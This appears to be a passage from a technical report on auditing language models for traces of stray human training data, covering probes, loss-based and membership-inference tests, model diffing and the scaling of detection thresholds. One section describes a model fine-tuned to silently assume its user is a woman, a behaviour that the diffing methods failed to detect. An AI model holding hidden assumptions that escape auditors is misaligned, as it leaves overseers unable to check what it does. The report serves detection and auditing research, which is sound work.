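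Steering tests the opposite change by adding a multiple of w to the activations. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering Mistral-7B and a similar model along the belief probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about characters' beliefs, including on tasks the probes weren't trained on. This is good evidence that later layers can respond to those directions. But adding a large vector may produce activations that never occur in normal use, so the auditor should keep the added vector within the range found on real text. If a physics model writes too poorly for this test, the auditor can still measure how its next-word probabilities change.

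### Having to name the concept first

A probe can detect only the properties its labels describe. An auditor who tests for beliefs may miss that a model has learned about gratitude. If the stray data were turnstile counts, none of these passages would help, and a better target might be whether a day is a working day.

With 20 concepts, the Bonferroni correction lowers the accepted false-alarm rate for each from 5% to 0.25%, so the rank test above would need at least 399 zero-dose models. As with thousands of latents, reducing each model to one score requires fewer of them. Here the score is the model's largest gain across the 20 concepts, measured in standard deviations of the zero-dose scores.

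SAEs and crosscoders don't need a list of concepts, so an auditor could use them to find a candidate concept and then test it with a probe. The probe would need new passages, because the ones used to find the concept would make it look easier to read than it is.

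## Whether loss and output tests detect smaller doses

A probe needs labels and a dictionary needs training, but an auditor can get a first answer from the model's ordinary predictions. The auditor runs held-out forum posts through the suspect and the zero-dose models and compares their loss, which for n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The unit is the nat. A model that gives every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats.

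Even a small dose could lower the loss a lot, because the easiest patterns to learn in text are also the most frequent. "The" makes up about 5% of English words, so a dose of 20,000 tokens contains it roughly 1,000 times. Suppose 100 equally common tokens make up half of all text, and the model learns only which 100 they are. Its loss would fall to about 8.4 nats without it learning any grammar, let alone a representation of people.

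Zero-dose models may start well above 10.8 nats, because training on physics lowers the probability of tokens that never occur there. Shilov and colleagues had a similar problem with Spanish. After pretraining, they fitted one offset for each vocabulary entry on Spanish and English text, weighting the English loss 100 times as heavily so that the offsets wouldn't harm performance on English. An auditor could compare models' losses before and after such a correction. A difference between models that remains afterward probably reflects more than token frequencies. Shilov and colleagues didn't apply the correction when they converted losses into equivalent numbers of Spanish tokens, so the resulting curve may partly reflect token frequencies.

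### How many test tokens are enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dose lowers the loss by only 0.02 nats and that the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation (SD) of 3 nats. If the auditor tests the two models on different posts, 5% false alarms and 5% misses require, for each model,

3.29² × (3² + 3²) / 0.02² ≈ 487,000 tokens

Testing both models on the same posts removes most of this noise, because a token that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the difference between the two losses has an SD of 1 nat, 27,000 tokens are enough. But tokens from the same post are not independent. With 200 tokens per post and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the requirement grows about fivefold (1 + 199 × 0.02), to 135,000 tokens from nearly 700 posts.

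That is still a small test set, but as with probes, more test data won't lower the limit set by the spread between seeds. If the average loss of zero-dose models has an SD of 0.05 nats, the smallest drop the auditor can reliably detect is 0.16 nats, eight times the effect. The spread could easily be this large, since a corpus of simulations doesn't determine how a model should predict English. Loss is therefore most promising for detecting the crude early gains from common words and formats, which may be much larger than 0.16 nats. The control models dosed with automatic error messages would show some of the same gains.

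Luo and colleagues used a version of this measure, bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

In a test on one-sentence descriptions of 2,344 historical events, models trained on historical text had higher surprisal on events after their cutoffs, while the surprisal of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, was fairly flat across event dates. This shows that the cutoffs had a large effect, but an average over many events can hide a small leak of later text.

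### Loss on texts the model trained on

If the auditor has the stray posts, a more sensitive test is to compare the model's loss on them with its loss on similar posts it was not trained on. Wei and colleagues tested this on the Hubble models, whose inserted texts were chosen at random. The table gives the AUC for telling inserted texts from held-out ones by loss alone, in the model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

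| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

It is nearly impossible to tell from a single text's loss whether the model saw that text once, but an auditor can pool results from many texts. If the losses of seen and unseen texts are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.54 means that their averages differ by 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting that difference with 5% false alarms and 5% misses takes about 1,100 texts of each kind. The stray forum has about 1,200 posts, so pooling might just reveal that the model processed it once, provided that 1,100 comparable unseen posts exist.

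Measuring loss was also more sensitive than checking whether a model could recite its training text. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss showed a significant effect at 4 copies, while recitation showed one only at 16. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a loss-based test scored 0.97 at identifying training texts even though none could be extracted from the model. In the same paper, the test got weaker as the training set grew relative to the model.

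These effects concern texts the model had trained on and may not extend to new text from the same source. When Wei and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into training, accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve and sometimes fell. However, their models had already learned English, so they could learn little of general use from a few more questions. A physics model can learn much more from its first forum posts, so its loss on unseen posts should fall sooner.

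### What goes wrong with small reference sets

Zarzecki and colleagues tested methods that pool evidence in this way. They took 2,000 documents from each of several sections of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and tested whether the methods could tell if a model had been trained on them. They used Pythia models of four sizes, from 0.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Half of the 32 cases used documents that had been left out of training.

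- LLM Dataset Inference combines loss and related scores, then tests whether the suspect texts differ from unseen reference texts. It was right in 28 cases. The other four were the web-page section, where it missed the training at every model size.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a language model write the reference texts, for auditors who have no real ones. It was right in 12.
- CoDeC measures how often another example from the same dataset, placed before a text, makes the model less confident about it. It flagged all 32 sets, so it was right in 16.

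No method gave different verdicts at different model sizes until Zarzecki and colleagues improved the reference texts for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. That method had done badly because its generator had too little text to learn from. A classifier that looked only at the wording could tell real passages from generated ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. With reference texts from a generator trained on nearly the full sections, that AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 23 of 32 cases. For one section, the proceedings of the European Parliament, the method missed the training in the smallest model but detected it in the three larger ones.

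Even the best method, LLM Dataset Inference, wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on the training questions of two benchmarks, probably because those questions differed from the test questions used as a reference. For a support forum, the obvious reference is posts written after the corpus was collected, but those also differ from the earlier posts because they discuss newer versions of the software.

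Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, show that dates can badly distort the results of such a test. They scored statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee with Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens. The scores mainly reflected each document's period and type. OLMo 2's training corpus is searchable, so they could check which documents it contained. Among documents of the same type and year, the scores did not separate those in the corpus from those missing.

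### Detecting one step of fine-tuning

The most sensitive output test so far has a different purpose, detecting whether a commercial provider has quietly changed a model. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange from five language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 variants of each model by fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, fine-tuning with LoRA, deleting a share of the weights, or adding random noise to them.

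Their own test sends the prompt "x" ten times to each version and records the log-probabilities of the first output token. These fluctuate slightly even in an unchanged model, because requests that share a processor affect each other's arithmetic. The test averages each token's log-probability and calculates the mean absolute difference between versions. It then shuffles the samples between the two groups many times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

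| Test | Average AUC | Smallest share of deleted weights it detected |
|---|---|---|
| First-token log-probabilities | 0.915 | 1/1,024, the smallest tried |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 1/2 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single chat. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every method. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

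This sensitivity doesn't carry over to the physics audit, because the test compares a model with an altered copy of itself. With separately trained models, it would flag every zero-dose model. The test also can't identify what changed, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend it as a cheap alarm that prompts a closer look. The dose experiment can borrow the benchmark's design, which grades changes in powers of two and scores every method on the same variants.

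### Describing a difference from outputs

Other methods try to describe the difference in words. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 real chatbot prompts and used two methods to generate hypotheses such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the first, a language model listed differences between the replies and summarised the recurring ones. In the second, they ran the replies through a separate model with an SAE and turned the features that differed most into hypotheses. These features described the text of the replies, not the internals of the compared models.

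Several criteria have been proposed for a good hypothesis. A judge model decides, on 500 new prompts, whether the behaviour is present and which reply shows more of it.

- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears.
- Accuracy is the share of those in which the predicted model shows more of it.
- Interestingness and abstraction are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models.

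They also report how many of a method's hypotheses hold up on the data that produced them. Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and is right 55% of the time. For traces of human data, rare but reliable behaviours matter more. The hypothesis that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice was one such case, with an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%.

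The two methods were about equally accurate, but the SAE's hypotheses were more literal. For example, it reported an increase in "pipe and hyphen characters" where the other method reported an increase in tables. A third method looked for the tokens on which the two models' predictions differed most, and these were mostly formatting. The first two methods would not work on a physics model that can barely write. The third could still run on forum posts, though it might find little except headers and signature lines.

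None of the criteria measures what a method missed. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but neither method detected it. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were suitable for revealing the assumption, and fewer than 7% of replies to those 57 showed it, a rate not significantly different from the original model's.

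### Loss as an alarm, and silence as evidence

The hidden assumption about the user is close to what a physics auditor fears, and ordinary outputs gave no sign of it. Other output tests also miss what models have learned, without any sign of failure. In the planted tests, an agent that could only chat with the models identified even the rough topic less than half as often as one with the lens results. Wei and colleagues inserted chats between people with assigned personalities into training. Given a username, the model performed close to chance at picking that person's description from ten. When it instead had to pick the username from a description, its best accuracy was 34%, on chats repeated 64 times. An auditor who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about these people.

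Direct questions can also produce false alarms. Arunkumar and colleagues gave language models only a date and asked whether US economic growth that quarter was above 2%. A model whose training text ended in 2011 reached an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, apparently by using general expectations about dates and periods. Zero-dose models could also do better than chance on questions about people, so they, rather than chance, are again the right baseline.

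Loss avoids some of these problems because it covers every token of the test text and doesn't require the auditor to think of the right question. It should also respond first, because pretraining builds a representation of people only if that improves predictions. The loss on human text should therefore fall by the time such a representation forms, and learning common words will usually have lowered it long before. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing loss, probes and dictionaries on the same graded doses. Later training could also reverse the order if it overwrites the model's predictions but leaves some of the representation in place.

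A fall in loss is poor evidence about what the model represents. The auditor can learn more by checking which tokens account for it. One test is to measure the loss on a forum reply twice, once after the question it answers and once after an unrelated question. The reply's words are the same both times, so the effect of their overall frequency cancels out. A model that has learned something about what the person asking wants should predict the reply better after the right question. A model that merely copies words from the question might do so too, so the questions should share as few words as possible with the replies, and the gain has to exceed that of the zero-dose models. If this gain appears only at a dose a hundred times higher than the one that first lowers the loss, then the lower loss at the doses in between reflects what the model has learned about text rather than about people.

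## Carrying a threshold from small models to large ones

An auditor may have to judge a model much larger than any reference model. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the computation for a training run grows with the square of model size, so training one model with 10 billion parameters takes as much computation as training a hundred with 1 billion. Experimenters will therefore have to measure the detection threshold in small models and extrapolate. They can't assume that the threshold falls as models grow, because size affects the model and the tool in opposite directions.

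### Easier to learn, harder to find

The biography experiments and the co-occurrence counts for the two OLMo models suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would lower the learning threshold.

But the activations of larger models are also harder to reconstruct with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained SAEs on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture. With the same number of active latents per token, larger models needed more total latents to reach a given reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

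This result concerns a dictionary's average error, which is weak evidence of which rare concepts the dictionary contains. If a larger model differed from a smaller one only by having more rare features, the allocation argument implies that common features would still get latents first and the frequency cutoff would not move. The cutoff would rise if the larger model also divided common concepts more finely or spread them over more dimensions, because the additional common features would take up latents. Nobody appears to have measured which of these happens.

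*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest dictionary has about 1 million latents at every model size. Researchers could use these SAEs to test words of different frequencies, as Templeton and colleagues did, and check whether the cutoff changes with model size.

### A gap of about 170

Two earlier results give a rough idea of the gap between what a model can represent and what a dictionary can show. OLMo-7B needed about 1,000 co-occurrences in 2 trillion tokens, or one per 2 billion tokens. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 12 million live latents, so by the live-latent rule it reaches concepts as rare as about one per 12 million tokens. The first frequency is about 170 times lower than the second, so a model could represent concepts far too rare for the dictionary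 to show.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The OLMo figure counts pairs of names that appear in the same training sequence, while the Claude figure counts single words. A relation that a model handles linearly is also different from a concept with its own latent, and the two models differ in size and training data.

The gap also depends on how much data the model trained on, because the learning threshold behaves like a count while the dictionary's cutoff is a frequency. At the first OLMo checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, the same count gives a gap of only about 3. In general, if a model needs c examples to learn something and trains on D tokens, a general dictionary needs about D/c live latents to show the rarest things the model has learned.

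The next table applies this to two models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using the same dictionary of 12 million live latents. The learning thresholds come from OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, which were trained on far more data than that.

| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 140 billion |
| Examples the model needs | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Examples the dictionary needs | 1,700 | 12,000 |
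| Detection threshold, as a count | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Detection threshold, as a share | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 12 million |

The larger model learns from a quarter as many examples as the smaller one, but the auditor needs three times as many examples to detect what it learned. As a share of the corpus, the detection threshold falls by more than half. Whether larger models are harder to audit can therefore depend on whether the auditor measures the dose as a number of examples or as a share of the corpus.

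A little oversampling would close even the larger gap, the factor of 170 for the stray forum. The auditor would raise the share of human posts in the dictionary's training text from 0.002% to about 0.34%.

### What larger dictionaries cost

Templeton and colleagues note that training an SAE takes computation proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before the error stopped improving grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, a dictionary with 170 times as many latents would need 28 times as many tokens and about 4,800 times the computation. Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break at some point, because each latent would receive fewer and fewer training examples. If the tokens had to grow in proportion to the latents, the dictionary would need about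 29,000 times the computation. Software that skips inactive latents reduces the computation in practice.

The 2025 conference version of the paper gives a formula for the lowest error at a given amount of computation:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

Here C is the computation as a fraction of that used to pretrain GPT-4, and an error of 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. Ten times the computation removes only about 18% of the error above 0.09, and halving that excess takes nearly 4,000 times the computation. The constant 0.09 may come from structure or noise in the activations that a sparse dictionary can't capture.

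Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. 7% of the latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without countermeasures. To prevent dead latents, they started each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. This left about 15 million live latents, more than Templeton and colleagues got from a dictionary twice the size. But when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation. The reconstructions probably miss many rare features.

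Most of the dictionaries documented in 2025 and 2026 are smaller. *Gemma Scope 2* includes crosscoders with up to about 1 million latents, but each covers four layers of one model rather than two models. Without special software, the computation for such multi-layer dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth, though the parameter count still grew quadratically. The whole Gemma Scope 2 collection required about 110 petabytes of storage and contains over 1 trillion trained parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025).

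Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two models using a crosscoder with about 250,000 latents. If the live-latent rule applies to crosscoders, this one would capture concepts that appear about once per 250,000 tokens, and the gap in the earlier calculation would be 8,000 instead of 170.

Training dictionaries for small reference models takes modest compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 12 hours on one H100 processor for an SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 processor-hours on older A100s for one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but 352 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same training text, so these figures are only a rough guide. *Crosscoding Through Time* trained its crosscoders on about 400 million tokens with a single A100. Labelling the latents can be expensive, though. Jiralerspong and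 Bricken sent about 500,000 queries to a Claude model for each experiment, on top of the 96 processor-hours per pair of models.

Collecting activations is less of an obstacle than it was. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model. Storing activations is harder than collecting them. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports that 1.28 billion activations from one layer of Llama-3.1 8B take up 9.5 tebibytes.

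A sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents reached nearly the same reconstruction quality when trained on 20 million activations used 64 times each as when trained on 1.28 billion used once. The number of different activations needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents, reaching 160 million for 128,000 latents.

This saving is risky for an auditor who wants rare features. If a feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that a set of U independent activations contains no example of it is

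(1 − p)^U

A feature present on one token in 5 million would appear about four times in 20 million activations, with a 2% chance of not appearing at all. The average latent in that dictionary was active about 40,000 times over the same set. Koriagin and colleagues chose the set's size by reconstruction quality, which would hardly change if the rare feature were missing. An auditor should therefore add human text before reducing the number of activations, since repeating a set can't supply a feature that isn't in it.

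### Fitting a line through the thresholds

Suppose the experimenters have measured the detection threshold T at several model sizes M, with the same error rates and audit budget at each. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log T = a + b log M

They fit this line to all but the largest size, check its prediction there, then refit with every size and extrapolate. The result needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the threshold measured at the new size 95% of the time. With n sizes, x for log M, and s for the typical scatter of the points around the line, the interval extends in each direction by

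t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x_new − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The multiplier t accounts for s being an estimate. It is 12.7 with three model sizes, because fitting the line leaves only one degree of freedom, and 3.2 with five sizes, which leave three.

In an invented example, the threshold is 1 million human tokens for a model with 100 million parameters, 600,000 for one with 316 million and 300,000 for one with 1 billion. All three points are within about 6% of the best-fit straight line on log-log axes. Extending that line to 10 billion parameters gives a threshold of about 93,000 tokens.

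| Basis of the fit | 95% interval at 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Three sizes, scatter estimated from the fit | 9,500 to 910,000 tokens |
| Five sizes over the same range, same line and scatter | 55,000 to 156,000 tokens |
| Three sizes, scatter known to be a factor of 1.4 | 18,000 to 480,000 tokens |

With three model sizes, the interval spans a factor of nearly 100. The slope is −0.52, with a 95% range from −1.10 to +0.06, so the experimenters couldn't be sure that the threshold falls with size.

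Adding two intermediate sizes helps a great deal and, with equal numbers of models at each size, would raise the total computation by only about a third. The second row is optimistic, though, because real thresholds will probably scatter more than these do. The experimenters can estimate the scatter by repeatedly resampling the seeds at each size and recalculating the threshold. The last row shows the result if the scatter has a standard deviation of a factor of 1.4.

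With only three model sizes, holding out the largest is a weak test, because a line always fits the other two perfectly. In the example, that line predicts 360,000 tokens at 1 billion parameters, close to the measured 300,000. But this prediction covers only a threefold increase in size, and the audit requires a tenfold increase. The held-out model should be larger than the next largest by about the same factor as the suspect model is larger than the largest reference model.

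A held-out test also fails if the largest case is undertrained. Koriagin and colleagues fitted their scaling law to three dictionary sizes and predicted reconstruction quality for a fourth, twice the size of the largest of the three. The prediction was good at 1.28 billion training tokens and worse with fewer, when the largest dictionary was still improving. The same could happen if the experimenters train their largest reference models too little.

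In the same study, Koriagin and colleagues closely fitted data from other layers and models by keeping the shape of their fitted curve and adjusting only its level. If response curves for human data also keep their shape, experimenters could compromise by taking the shape from small models and training only a few large ones to determine the curve's position. They would still need zero-dose models at the large size to set the limit of blank.

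### Where a straight line fails

Extrapolating the tool's score at one dose as models grow is unsafe if there is an abrupt learning transition like the one in the biography experiments. A curve fitted only to models below the critical size would have predicted almost no learning in the larger ones. A continuous measure doesn't remove the problem, because Gu and colleagues found abrupt changes in the loss too. They warn that small models may give little or no indication of how well larger ones will learn from a small part of the data. Fitting a steeper curve doesn't solve the problem either, since an exponential they fitted to the training time needed at larger shares of biographies predicted less than half the time actually needed at a share of 25%.

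Extrapolating the threshold is safer than extrapolating accuracy, because experimenters locate the transition at each model size and track how it moves. In the biography experiments, the transition's position changed smoothly with size even though accuracy did not. The doses have to go high enough to find the transition in the smallest models. If a tool detects nothing in those models even at a dose of 1%, their threshold is above 1%, and the fit should include 1% as a lower bound.

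The detection threshold can still change direction at the model size where one limit overtakes the other. In the earlier table, the model's learning sets the threshold at 1 billion parameters and the dictionary sets it at 7 billion, and the two limits cross at about 1.7 billion. Above that size, the threshold, as a count, would rise, while a line fitted to smaller models would keep falling. The experimenters should therefore fit the two limits separately and use whichever is higher at the suspect model's size. They can estimate the learning limit with dictionaries trained on plenty of human text, and the dictionary limit with the dictionary size and text mix that the auditor will use.

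Model size and the amount of training data also need separate treatment. Suppose the threshold, as a count of human tokens, follows

T ∝ M^−a × D^b

where D is the total number of training tokens. If D always grows in proportion to M, the measured slope is b − a, and the data can't distinguish a = 0.5 and b = 0 from a = 1.5 and b = 1. Both predict the same threshold for a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. But if the suspect trained on 2 trillion tokens, the second predicts a threshold ten times higher.

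The exponent b is 0 if the model needs a fixed number of human tokens and 1 if it needs a fixed share. The experimenters can therefore measure b with the extra models that test whether the count or the share matters. Some of these train on five times the usual data, but at 100 million parameters that takes only 5% of the computation of an ordinary run at 1 billion parameters. However, small models reach the limits of their capacity sooner, which should push b towards 1, so at least one group of extra models should be as large as the biggest reference models.
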